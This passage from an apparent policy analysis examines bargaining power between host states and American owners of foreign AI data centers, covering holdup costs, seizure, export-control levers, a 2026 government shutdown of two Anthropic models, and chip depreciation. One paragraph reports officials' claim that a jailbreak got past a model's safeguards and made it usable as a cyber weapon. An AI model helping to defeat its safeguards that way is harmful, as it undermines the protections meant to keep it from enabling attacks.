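If moving takes three months, leaving costs the operator $600 million in lost income and $1 billion for the building. That $1.6 billion total is 3.6 times the $441 million cost of doubling the power price, so the host could raise the price to 4.6 times its original level before the operator would do better to leave. The table compares this operator with a company that has not yet built and would open later if it chose another country.

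| Delay from going elsewhere | Highest power price before building | Highest power price once the cluster is running |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 times the original | 4.6 times the original |
| 1 year | 2.2 times the original | 8.7 times the original |

On these assumptions, building the cluster more than triples the price the host can charge. A company that goes elsewhere before buying its chips only postpones its income. Once it has bought them, any time they sit idle is income lost for good, because they keep aging, and the company also has to pay for a second building.

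The same limits can be stated as a charge on revenue. In the model, 5% more revenue raises the life-cycle value by about 8.5%, or $850 million. If losing revenue lowers the value at the same rate, the host could charge up to about 9% of revenue when moving takes three months and 20% when it takes a year.

These limits are probably too high. The calculation ignores taxes, which would absorb part of the lost income, and it treats the chips as new throughout the move. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that monthly revenue could fall into the tens of millions before the operator replaces the chips. An operator could also stay until its chips are old and install their replacements elsewhere. But a host that stopped the chips from leaving could demand much more. At 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, 100 MW costs about $66 million a year, so a new cluster could cover its power bill even at 30 times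 that price.

The figures are for a US site and fit some foreign projects better than others. Microsoft pays for its own data centers in the UAE, so it could face this kind of demand. At Stargate UAE, the Emirati company G42 could bear part of any increase in the power price.

### From taxes to seizure

A host state can use many instruments besides the price of electricity. This section ranks them from mildest to most severe, by how much control the operator loses and how hard the damage is to repair.

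A host can take more money while leaving the operator in charge by ending a tax holiday, raising the tax rate on profits or charging duty on imported servers. In the Carnegie model, losing the usual state tax incentives costs an American site $338 million, and a 20% tariff on servers costs $172 million if buyers bear 60% of it. A tax on profits alone would rarely drive out a running cluster, because the operator keeps part of whatever it earns. Server duties matter most when the operator replaces its chips, which is also when it can most easily move elsewhere.

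Higher power prices are harder to escape, especially where the state owns the utilities, and they are easy to justify. In *The Landlord Question*, Marks cites a Saudi research center's figures of 4.8 cents per kilowatt-hour for cloud computing companies in the kingdom and about 9 cents for American industry. Saudi Arabia could almost double its price and still match the American average. The same center projects that AI data centers could use up to 11.6% of the country's electricity by 2030 if growth is high, and the state might then be unable to afford the low price. An operator might not know whether the government had raised the price to exploit it or to balance the budget.

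A host can use permits to apply pressure without asking for money. It can delay a building approval, a water allocation or the grid capacity for the next phase, and blame the delay on procedure. In the model, a three-month delay to a new 100 MW phase would cost about $178 million. The host has the most leverage when a campus is only partly built, because the company still needs its approval for the rest.

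Data rules can require companies to keep certain data in the country or limit who may process it. The direct cost may be small, but the rules can tie customers to the site and make every later demand harder to refuse. Marks compares the host to a landlord whose tenants keep their data and customer relationships on the property, and argues that these tenants can't switch suppliers as easily as a buyer of oil can. He adds that inference is fairly easy to move, while training tends to lock customers in. Without such rules, a company that serves users from several countries could shift much of its inference elsewhere if the price rose.

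Requiring a local partner gives a domestic company a share of the profits and a say in how the site is run. It also gives local engineers experience with the machines. The host would need that experience if it ever wanted to run the cluster alone, so a partnership that looks like ordinary industrial policy can make a later seizure more attractive.

The host can demand priority access, taking computing power instead of cash. It might reserve a tenth of the chips for its ministries, which would cost the operator about $20 million a month at first, or claim the right to use the whole site in an emergency. The operator loses more than the market price of that computing power if it has no spare capacity elsewhere and has to turn away its own customers.

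In an interruption, the host stops the cluster altogether, for example by cutting its power. The operator loses almost $200 million a month, but the host collects nothing, so an interruption is useful mainly as a threat or as a way to win another demand. It also hurts local users, who may include the host's own ministries.

A host that seizes a cluster takes over the site and either runs the machines or sells them. It could return the cluster later, but foreign investors would still remember the seizure.

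### What is a seized cluster worth?

No published source appears to put a value on a seized AI cluster. At Stargate UAE's cost of $30 million per megawatt, a 100 MW site would cost about $3 billion to replace, and the owner would also lose the income from it. The host would gain much less than that, because a cluster depends on things the host would not get by seizing the building.

A host that takes control of a cluster may not get the models. The weights may not be stored on the site, or the company may be able to delete them first. Any copy of a proprietary model that remained would fall behind without access to the provider, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues note of AI systems in general. The host could still run open models, which anyone can download. China leads in these, according to *If Compute is the New Oil*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

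The machines need software fixes, spare parts and people who know how to keep thousands of chips working together. The host could take parts from some servers to repair others, but the cluster would shrink over time. Local engineers could probably run a smaller system, especially if a local partner had trained them. Keeping a very large training run going would be harder, because a few failures can interrupt work on the whole cluster.

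Suppose the host seized the cluster and could rent out half as much computing as the original operator, at half the price. It would take in $50 million a month at first, or about $44 million after paying for power, and would still have to cover staff and repairs. If it instead left the operator in place and charged it 9% to 20% of revenue, it could collect $18 million to $40 million a month without running anything. Seizure would therefore bring in little more than the highest charge the operator might accept, and the host would lose the operator's expertise and probably its foreign suppliers. A government that wants income would do better to demand a share of revenue than to seize the cluster.

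The host's calculation changes if it has another buyer. Brookings notes that standalone GPUs such as Nvidia's H100 and H200 are portable enough to smuggle, while some other AI chips are much harder to steal. According to Marks, Chinese AI companies are short of computing power and would be natural customers for Gulf data centers. A host that had already given up on American technology could sell them the chips or rent them the whole site, perhaps for much more than $50 million a month. Model weights on the site could be worth even more, since a rival could copy them without moving any machines.

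A cluster that an American company owns is therefore a fairly good hostage, because its owner would hate to lose it and it is of limited use to a host that wants to keep working with American suppliers. If the cluster is worth a quarter as much to the host as to the owner, it must be worth at least 8 to the owner to work as a hostage in the earlier two-sided game. That minimum is 6 if the hostage is useless to the host, and 12 if it is worth half as much to the host as to the owner. A foreign buyer for the chips would raise the minimum by making the cluster more valuable to the host.

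### Leverage over a company and over a government

So far the host has been bargaining with a company over money. It may also want something from the owner state, such as a security guarantee or looser rules on chips. To get that, it must host enough computing power that the loss would matter to the owner government.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare hosts to the members of OPEC, the group of oil exporters, and argue that even a single-digit percentage of the world's supply of AI compute would probably be enough to do real harm, if the host could credibly take it offline. The Gulf states could reach that range. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that together they could account for 5% to 10% of new global AI chip capacity. Brookings warns that if much of the American AI industry came to depend on foreign sites, host states could gain "structural leverage"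 over American decisions. Because relocation is so expensive, the United States would find it hard to escape that leverage in a crisis. Brookings compares the danger to dependence on Taiwan for advanced chips, though it doubts that data centers will ever be as concentrated.

Hosting a cluster gives a state less leverage than exporting oil does. An oil exporter can sell its oil to almost anyone, while a data center host depends on foreign chips and software to produce computing power. CSIS points out that there is no single place where one country can capture computing power, and concludes that the scope for pressure is "far more limited and conditional" than with oil. The leverage is also mostly in the future, since the Gulf still hosts so few of the world's AI chips. A threat to take a cluster offline is credible only if the host can bear its own losses, including tax income, local services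 and its supplier's goodwill.

### What holds hosts back

The need for new chips is a strong reason for a host state to be careful about what it demands. A copper mine keeps producing copper after a government takes it over, but a cluster loses much of its value within a few years. In *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (1987), the political scientist Stephen Kobrin concluded that companies lose bargaining power to host states very slowly, and may even gain it, in industries where technology keeps changing and companies integrate their operations globally. AI chips fit this description well, although Kobrin studied manufacturing and not data centers.

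The threat of losing chip exports protects a cluster best against extreme acts. Washington would probably stop exports to a country that seized an American cluster, but it might not risk a whole partnership over a higher power price or a slow permit. A host could therefore make many small demands, each too minor to provoke a response. The protection is also weaker if the company has nowhere else to install its next chips, because the host can then ask for more each time the chips are replaced.

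A host's reputation affects whether it gets the next data center, even when the owner government does nothing. Klein and colleagues argued that companies often keep their promises because a partner they cheated would withdraw future business. In the Carnegie model, before accounting for the war with Iran, a site in the UAE was worth 3.5% more than an American one, or about $350 million. Based on the American power figures, raising the UAE's power price by about 80% would cancel that advantage. An existing operator might tolerate an increase several times as large. A host that charged existing operators the most they would tolerate would therefore deter new ones, unless it could convince them that they would be treated better.

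The war makes new investors even harder to attract. In the model's short-war scenario, which assumes a six-month delay and higher insurance and construction costs, the UAE site is worth 1.7% less than the American one, and in the prolonged-war scenario it is worth 7.8% less. If the UAE used the first buildings of the Abu Dhabi campus to extract concessions, it would also put at risk planned capacity 24 times as large as theirs.

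The prospect of losing future projects restrains a host only as long as it expects to get them. Hale (2026), in *'We're going to keep it all in this country'*, reported on November 23 that President Trump was looking to ban American companies from building AI data centers in foreign countries. Such a ban could weaken this restraint on countries that already host American data centers, because they would have no new projects to lose. They would still need replacement chips, but Washington would be relying on that need alone to restrain them.

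### Has any host tried it?

No host state is known to have seized a running, foreign-owned AI cluster or pressed its owner for better terms. The closest recent example is in Thailand, which asked operators to suspend 49 data center projects until it had completed a legal framework for large sites, according to Tom's Hardware's *Thailand asks data center operators to suspend 49 buildouts*. The request came during construction, after companies had committed money but before the sites could earn any. The timing resembles holdup, but a government that wants better rules for a fast-growing industry might do the same without planning to extract more from investors.

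Ireland and Singapore also changed their terms after attracting many data centers. In 2021 Ireland's regulator stopped new grid connections for data centers around Dublin. It began allowing them again in December 2025, but required new sites to have their own generators or batteries and to get 80% of their electricity from renewable sources within six years. Singapore stopped new construction in 2019 and has allowed only limited growth since 2022. Both governments applied their restrictions to new projects, so existing operators may have gained from the shortage of capacity.

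Spain went further with another kind of immobile investment. In 2007 it guaranteed a fixed price for renewable electricity over the life of each plant, which attracted about €13 billion of foreign money. After the financial crisis it could not afford the program, and between 2010 and 2014 it cut payments to plants that were already running. Spain had not planned to trap investors, but they could not move their solar panels elsewhere. Quinn Emanuel counts more than fifty arbitration cases against Spain, with claims of over $10 billion, and reports that investors won most of those decided so far. A Gulf state that sells power to data centers below cost could one day face the same choice between funding a subsidy and cutting it.

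The lack of a confirmed case of a host state exploiting a foreign-owned cluster is only weak evidence that hosts will behave well, because few large foreign clusters have been running for long. The Gulf governments are also still waiting for most of the chips they want, so for now they have good reason to treat the owners well.

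## What can the owner state withhold from a host?

A cluster in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh needs AI models, software updates, spare parts, people who know the machines and, after a few years, new chips. American companies supply most of these, and the American government can order them to stop. Some cutoffs would hurt the host state within hours, while others could take years to have an effect.

| What the owner state withholds | When the host would feel it | What would still run |
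|---|---|---|
| Access to hosted models | Within hours | The chips, and any other model the host can load on them |
| Software and security updates | After weeks or months | Everything already installed, at growing risk of attack |
| Spare parts and staff | Within days if Americans run the site, much later if local engineers do | A slowly shrinking cluster |
| Licenses for the next chips | When the next delivery is due | Every installed chip |

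Only the first row is based on a recorded case. The others are inferences from how clusters work, because no published source seems to measure how long a cluster would last without American support.

### How quickly each cutoff would bite

Models are the quickest thing to withhold because most customers never have a copy. Customers send requests to machines that the developer controls, and the developer can stop responding at any time. When the US government ordered the American developer Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models in June 2026, it gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

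Hosting the chips would not protect a state's access to the models. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity?* that customers who reached the models through large cloud platforms lost them at the same time as everyone else, because the order applied to the developer. An Emirati ministry using one of those models would have lost it even if the chips were in Abu Dhabi.

If the owner state withholds updates, a cluster keeps running, but newly discovered security flaws stay unpatched. That danger is growing. Anthropic reported that a preview of its most advanced model had, on its own, found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. American export law covers at least some of the software. The July 2026 rule for the UAE, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), lists software and technical know-how for certain AI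 chips alongside the chips themselves, but it is unclear whether this includes routine updates.

Losing spare parts would shrink a cluster gradually. If, for illustration, 5% of the chips failed each year and nobody could replace them, 86% would still work after three years; at 10% a year, 73% would. Losing staff could stop a cluster much sooner. OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate Stargate UAE, so their departure could stop it within days unless Emirati engineers were ready to take over. Humain would suffer less because it runs its own sites. Export law can restrict what Americans do as well as what they sell. The July rule lifted one such restriction for the UAE, on work related to missile systems, but no published source seems to describe a similar restriction for data center staff.

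If the owner state refuses licenses for new chips, every installed chip keeps running. The operator of a new cluster might not be affected for four years, the replacement cycle in the Carnegie model, but a host that is still building would be affected immediately. The first two buildings in Abu Dhabi have room for about 60,000 of Nvidia's newest chips and earn nothing without them. In the Carnegie model, opening a 100 MW site a year late costs $543 million, so a year without chips would cost more than $1 billion for those two buildings and more than $5 billion for the whole of Stargate UAE. The model's figures are for American sites, and G42 might share the loss with its partners. Still, holdup can work in both directions. A host that has paid for a building and a grid connection in the desert can't easily use them for anything else, so Washington can ask for more before it approves the next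 delivery.

### Weaponized interdependence

In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman named this kind of power weaponized interdependence. They argued that global finance and communications run through networks in which a few hubs handle most of the traffic. A state that controls a hub can cut others off from the network, which they called the chokepoint effect. It can also watch what passes through the hub, which they called the panopticon effect. Their examples were the messaging system that banks use for international payments and the internet's infrastructure.

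To use a hub on its territory this way, a state also needs legal authority over the companies that run it and institutions that can turn a political decision into an order those companies will obey. The pressure works only if others can't easily bypass the hub. The United States has the authority and the institutions for both chips and models, but whether others can bypass its hubs is less certain, especially for models.

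A host state controls no such hub, because other countries can host data centers too.

The panopticon effect could also apply to a host state. Anthropic kept customer data from its Fable 5 model for 30 days to investigate misuse, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A ministry that used the model would have left a temporary record of its requests with an American company, though this does not mean the American government saw them.

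### The shutdown of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of partners an early version of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Chow (2026) reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* that the company released two models with similar technology on June 9. Mythos 5 went only to trusted partners, while Fable 5 had extra safeguards and was open to the public.

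On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the U.S. Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, according to Fortune (2026).

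The government and Anthropic disagreed about the reason. Officials believed that someone had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's side as told by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, that it made the model usable as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could find. Tech Policy Press, citing a single source, mentions another possible motive, the fear that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

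The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation, and the department had used them before to block chip sales to China. Bloomberg published the Anthropic letter on June 16. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department relied on Part 744 of the export regulations, specifically a section on military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China. The department also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

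Both legal essays question whether using a model counts as an export. A customer sends a question and receives an answer but never sees the weights. The department had also treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the controls already covered it. A lawsuit filed on June 23 challenged the order on these grounds.

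Washington's legal power over hosted clusters may be less open to doubt than the power it used in June. If an American company stores weights on machines in Abu Dhabi, the technology itself has left the United States, and Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls.

On June 26 the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. It withdrew all the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day, according to Fortune (2026). DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for and address security problems.

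### What governments and companies did next

Allied leaders were alarmed. President Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be a mistake for Canada not to diversify.

France later said it would replace the American data company Palantir with a domestic supplier and cited the Anthropic case, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. G7 leaders meeting at Évian discussed a "trusted partners" arrangement to get around the block, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026). Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the EU sent a delegation to Washington to plan regular talks on models, chips and cybersecurity,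 and kept seeking access to Mythos. The only reaction on record from a Gulf host was mild. Omran Sharaf, the UAE's assistant foreign minister for science and technology, told Axios that trusted partners should help design such controls instead of having them imposed.

The heads of American technology companies, including Nvidia and Adobe, pressed the administration to restore access. Alex Stamos, a security executive, told The Verge that companies were rushing to sign backup contracts with foreign suppliers of open models. OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, in stages because of government concerns.

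Washington kept its power to withdraw access again. A July 2 Fortune article (2026) described the result as, in effect, a licensing regime for leading models, with officials improvising the rules.

In June, the American government made its demands of an American company, and there is no report that it asked any foreign government for a concession in return for access. Christakis likewise argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally. The episode is strong evidence that the American government can shut down a model worldwide in one evening, but it provides no evidence on whether a host would make concessions if threatened with a shutdown.

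Carrying out a threat against a single host would disrupt American customers less than the June order did. That order cut them off too, because Anthropic could not identify the foreigners among them, but a company can usually block a whole country by location. The threat might also hurt the host less than Washington hoped. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) argued that the short-term harm to Europe was limited, because OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.5 remained available and open models were only months behind. To put significant pressure on a host, Washington would probably have to cut off every leading American model at once.

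### Chip licenses as a bargaining tool

Withholding chip licenses works more slowly than cutting off a model, but Washington has already used licenses to bargain with a host. It began restricting advanced chips for China in October 2022 and later restricted sales to countries that might pass them on. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration extended the controls worldwide with the AI diffusion rule. Eighteen close allies received preferential access, and countries under arms embargoes received almost none. All other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, faced limits on the computing power they could import. The rule also put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time.

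Governments in the middle group, including much of eastern Europe, objected. In May 2025, before the main obligations took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Even so, Egan's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) argued that other countries had received a clear signal that the United States was willing and able to control their access to AI computing. The administration at first promised a replacement, but on July 14, 2026, the official in charge of export controls told Congress that it no longer planned one, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

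Without a general rule, Washington bargained country by country. The UAE made its promises on China and investment in May 2025, and the chips followed in installments. Microsoft's license came in September, and in November the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met strict security and reporting requirements. At the ratio of chips to power in Humain's orders, G42's allotment would use little more than a tenth of Stargate UAE's power capacity, so G42 still had good reason to keep Washington satisfied.

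The Commerce Department loosened these controls on July 10, 2026. It moved the UAE into a group of countries with favorable export treatment and created a list of approved recipients who no longer need licenses for advanced AI chips.

| Recipient in the UAE | License needed for advanced chips? | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies | No | Excludes state-owned companies and government contractors |
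| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No, until April 6, 2027 | Must become "U.S. companies" or apply again |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | No | Approval also covers their subsidiaries |
| MGX, the state-backed fund | Yes | The department intends to review applications favorably |
| Everyone else | Yes | May apply to join the list |

The department justified the change partly by the UAE's help in the war with Iran and its investment in the United States. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips* (Freifeld, 2026) also linked the change to the UAE's growing role in American strategy toward Iran. Washington could use the licensing system to reward a useful partner as well as to refuse exports.

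### Did Washington give up its leverage?

The rule weakens Washington's leverage over the UAE in two respects. Before July, the Emirati government and the eight American companies had to wait for the Commerce Department to approve their chips. Now the chips can arrive unless the department intervenes, and intervening would mean a public break with a partner and a fight with some of America's largest companies. The UAE can also stockpile chips while relations are good, which would help it hold out in a later dispute.

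But Washington can tighten the controls again quickly. Approved recipients remain subject to Part 744 of the regulations, which the department used against Anthropic in June. A similar letter to Nvidia could probably bring back the license requirement for the UAE overnight. The department also issued the July rule without public consultation and put it into effect the same day, so it could presumably reverse the rule the same way. No published source seems to connect the June letter to the July rule, but the link follows from the legal texts.

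Washington's leverage over G42 and Core42 may even have grown. Their approval ends automatically on April 6, 2027 unless the department acts. Washington can therefore cut them off by doing nothing, which makes the threat more believable because nobody has to take the blame for carrying it out. The companies can keep their status by becoming "U.S. companies", but the rule does not define the term. If G42 moved its legal home to the United States, the UAE would have placed another valuable asset, the company building the Abu Dhabi campus, under American law.

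The practical change is also smaller than the headlines suggested. The department expects about 50 fewer license applications a year. The law firm Morgan Lewis writes that the rule does not generally ease exports of advanced chips to the UAE, and another firm, Greenberg Traurig, warns that some Emirati companies may benefit less than the coverage implied. On balance, the concession changed how the department exercises control more than how much control it has. The department used to decide on each shipment in advance, and now it mainly decides who stays on the list.

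### Do cutoffs drive hosts away?

One objection to using any of these levers is that each use gives hosts a reason to look for substitutes. Woodward and Rogoyski write that "coercion invites exit", and their best evidence comes from satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal for years, and after it stopped in 2000 it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own navigation systems. Even America's European allies paid for a duplicate, Galileo, because of the risk of losing the signal. By that reasoning, hosts would look for alternatives even if Washington never cut anyone off.

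France's decision on Palantir and the backup contracts fit this pattern. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues more broadly that chips are not a permanent chokepoint, because developers learn to do more with fewer of them and a gray market is growing faster than enforcement.

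The evidence against the objection is at least as strong so far. In late June, while Fable 5 was still switched off, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals. Efforts to become independent often still rely on American suppliers. According to the Center for a New American Security's Sovereign AI Index, which Woodward and Rogoyski cite, about 70% of national AI projects involve a foreign partner, and four fifths of those partners are American. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that the shutdown led allies to rethink their dependence, but that European and American cybersecurity specialists continued to trust each other.

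Much of the evidence for exit consists of statements made within weeks of the shutdown, when leaders had strong reasons to sound determined. Building an alternative takes years, so it is too early to rule out a slower shift. For now, most allies seem to be hedging, as Europe did with satellite navigation when it built Galileo but kept using GPS.

Hedging is also much easier against some cutoffs than others. Cutting off access to a model takes effect fastest, but a company can switch to another model in days if it has a contract and some computing power ready. Denying chip licenses takes longer to do damage but is much harder to hedge against, because a company can't quickly replace its chip supplier.

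Some Europeans instead concluded from June that Europe should host more American computing clusters. AI Frontiers argues that Washington would then think harder before cutting Europe off, because Europe could in return withhold computing power that American companies need. As evidence of that need, it cites Anthropic's agreement to pay $1.25 billion a month through 2029 for capacity at a competitor's data center.

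## Which side has more to lose, and how does that change as chips age?

If Europe hosted more American computing clusters, a break with Washington would hurt both sides, but probably not equally. Political economists call this asymmetric interdependence. The side that would lose less can more easily threaten a break.

### Dependence and power

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that a government's ability to stop trading with another country gives it influence if the other country gains a lot from the trade and would struggle to replace it. The same trade can matter very differently to the two partners. In 1938 Bulgaria did more than half of its trade with Germany, but this was less than 2% of Germany's trade. Similarly, Microsoft's chips in the UAE matter far more to their Emirati users than to America's overall supply of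 computing power.

In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguished sensitivity from vulnerability. Sensitivity is how much a country suffers from a cutoff before it changes its policies, and vulnerability is how much it still suffers after adapting as well as it can. Two countries that import the same share of their oil may be equally sensitive to an embargo, but if only one can switch to its own wells at moderate cost, the other is more vulnerable. Keohane and Nye thought vulnerability mattered more for power, because a country that can adapt cheaply has little reason to give in.

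In these terms, a host state is very sensitive to losing an American AI model but more vulnerable to losing chip licenses, because it can replace a model far more easily than a chip supplier.

### How quickly chips lose value

Each side's potential loss also depends on how much the chips are still worth, and experts disagree about how quickly that value falls. The investor Michael Burry argues that technology companies spread the cost of their chips over too many years, and estimates that this will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to Fortune (2025). The research firm Alpine Macro replied that new software makes old chips faster and that inference keeps them in demand. Epoch AI estimates that a data center with 1 GW of computing equipment costs about $13 billion a year if the equipment lasts three years, but $7 billion if it lasts seven.

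Some of the disagreement comes from confusing different kinds of value. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) distinguishes three: what a chip earns in its owner's business (value in use), what a buyer would pay for it (exit value), and what the same computing power would cost to buy today (replacement value). These can differ widely for the same chip.

The chips last well physically. Google Cloud retired its last P100 chips nine years after their launch (Zeoli, 2026, *How Long Does a GPU Last?*). On one American research cluster, annual replacement rates were only 0.36% for A100s and 0.82% for H100s, though this amounted to just six chips. At the higher rate, 97% of a cluster's chips would still work after four years without any replacements. That is much slower than the 5% to 10% annual decline used earlier to illustrate a lack of spare parts, so withholding replacement chips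 would be a weak form of pressure.

A chip's earnings fall much sooner. Zeoli calculates that an H100 bought in late 2023 cost $40,000, including its share of the server and network. After running costs, it earned $32,500 in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third. At current prices it would earn about $12,000 in each of the next three years, so the first two years would account for half of its six-year earnings.

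As chips age, their resale price falls further than other measures of their value. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports that by March 2026, almost six years after its release, the A100 had lost 84% of its price on eBay, and the older V100 had lost 99%. Yet an A100 still rents for about three times what it costs to run. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* notes that a used chip is worth little to most buyers because they would also need power, cooling, networking and expertise. A host that took over an old cluster would therefore usually gain more by running it than by selling the parts.

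Aging chips can also regain value for a time. The price of one-year H100 rental contracts rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026 because demand had outgrown supply. During such a shortage, even an aging cluster is valuable enough for the host and owner states to fight over.

### A one-gigawatt example

No published source seems to calculate how each side's losses change over the life of a hosted cluster. The example below does this for a 1 GW cluster. It rests on these assumptions:

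- The cluster costs $30 billion, of which $20 billion is for chips and other computing equipment and $10 billion for buildings and power. The total and the approximate split come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025).
- The operator replaces the chips after four years, as in the Carnegie model. They could run for longer, but newer chips do more work with the same electricity.
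- For their cost, the chips earn as much as Zeoli's H100. After running costs, that is about $16 billion in the first year, then $9 billion, $7 billion and $6 billion.
- The buildings last 15 years and lose value evenly.
- The side that paid for the cluster keeps 90% of the earnings. The other side gets 10%, as taxes or fees.
- After a break, nobody can use the cluster.
- Each government acts together with its own companies.
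- The figures leave out interest and the profits from later generations of chips.

| When the break happens | American loss if an American company paid | Host's loss if an American company paid | American loss if the host paid | Host's loss if the host paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0, when the cluster opens | $44 billion | $4 billion | $4 billion | $44 billion |
| Year 2 | $20 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $20 billion |
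| Year 4, before new chips arrive | $7 billion | $0 | $0 | $7 billion |

At year 0, the side that paid would lose 90% of the $38 billion that the chips would have earned, plus the $10 billion buildings, which is more than eleven times the other side's loss. The paying side is the American one when an American company pays, as Microsoft did in the UAE, and the host when the host pays, as Saudi Arabia does for Humain's chips. In either case, the paying side's possible loss falls by more than half in two years.

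The cluster could cost more than in the example. The brokerage Bernstein estimates $35 billion per gigawatt, and Nvidia has given a figure of $50 billion to $60 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). The cluster could also earn less, because Zeoli's H100 started work during a severe shortage. But the Carnegie model implies first-year revenue of about $24 billion for a gigawatt at full capacity, compared with the $16 billion used here.

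By the end of year 2, the side that paid has received $22.5 billion of the $30 billion it spent. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes even faster payback, with a new data center's revenues and profits typically exceeding the initial outlay after only a few quarters. Early payback makes a break easier for the company to survive, but it doesn't reduce the future earnings that the other government can threaten.

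The table leaves out the advantage the host always has because the machines are on its soil. After a break, it might keep the cluster running and earn a quarter of the normal amount, as estimated earlier for a seized cluster. If the host had paid for the cluster, its loss at year 0 would then fall from $44 billion to $35 billion. If an American company had paid, the host would come out almost $6 billion ahead at year 0 and $2 billion ahead at year 2. In that case, only its need for new chips and future projects would deter it from a break.

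### When the chips are replaced

By year 4 the operator is ready to replace the chips, and the owner state is in its best position since construction began. If an American company paid for the cluster, it now risks only a $7 billion building, and it can install its next chips in another country. If the host paid, it has a $7 billion building that is almost worthless without new chips, which Washington can withhold.

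How long Washington keeps this advantage depends on who buys the new chips. If the American company installs another $20 billion worth, its possible loss rises from $7 billion to about $42 billion, and the host regains its leverage. If the host buys them, the host's possible loss rises by the same amount, and Washington keeps its advantage.

Operators can avoid such large swings by replacing a quarter of the chips every year. The future earnings at stake for the paying side would then range from about $9 billion to $18 billion, instead of from zero to $34 billion. Each year Washington could withhold chips, but each refusal would affect only a quarter of the cluster.

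Models need replacing much more often than chips. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can easily switch between models. A leading model's share of revenue halved within twelve weeks and fell by 96% in its first year, mostly because rivals released newer models. A host that lost access to new American models could therefore fall behind within months, while its chips were still almost new.

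How much this would hurt the host depends on what it uses the models for. In programming, a leading model lost half its share in nine weeks, but in translation it lost none. The market was also growing so fast that a typical leading model still on sale after a year brought in about as much money as before. An old model would still be useful to a ministry that mainly translates documents, but much less useful to a software company competing with foreign rivals. Stolen model weights lose their commercial value just as quickly, which makes them less tempting to a host that can't also copy the next version.

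### What the cluster is used for

The example counts only money, but the damage from a break also depends on who was using the cluster.

If an American developer lost access to a cluster in the host state while training a model, the developer would suffer most. It could keep copies of the unfinished model elsewhere, but it would need another large cluster to continue, and Brookings describes training clusters as costly and slow to rebuild. A delay of a few months is serious because a leading model can lose half its market share in twelve weeks. The host would lose income, but few of its citizens would notice.

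So far, American developers have little training at risk in the Gulf. According to Marks, they have contracted for most of their training capacity through 2027 in long-term deals with Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Broadcom. Another obstacle to training there is that nobody has settled whose laws would govern the weights of an American model trained in Saudi Arabia.

When a cluster serves the host's own ministries, hospitals and companies, the host has more to lose. The American operator would lose some customers, while the host could lose services that people use every day. Countries can't store AI services as they store oil or gas, so the disruption would begin at once. The operator could serve the same users from another country, but only if both governments allowed it. In a serious dispute, Washington might cut off remote access as well.

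If a cluster serves users around the world, its operator could send their requests to other data centers, though replies would be slower. That requires spare capacity, which was scarce in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes customers competing to pay $14 an hour for a single chip on Amazon's cloud. Some users in other countries would probably lose service, although their governments had no part in the dispute. The host might gain influence over those governments, but it could also lose their trust.

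Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that operators use new chips for training and move them to inference as they age. If so, an American developer would depend most on a foreign site just after installing new chips, when the chips' remaining earnings are also highest.

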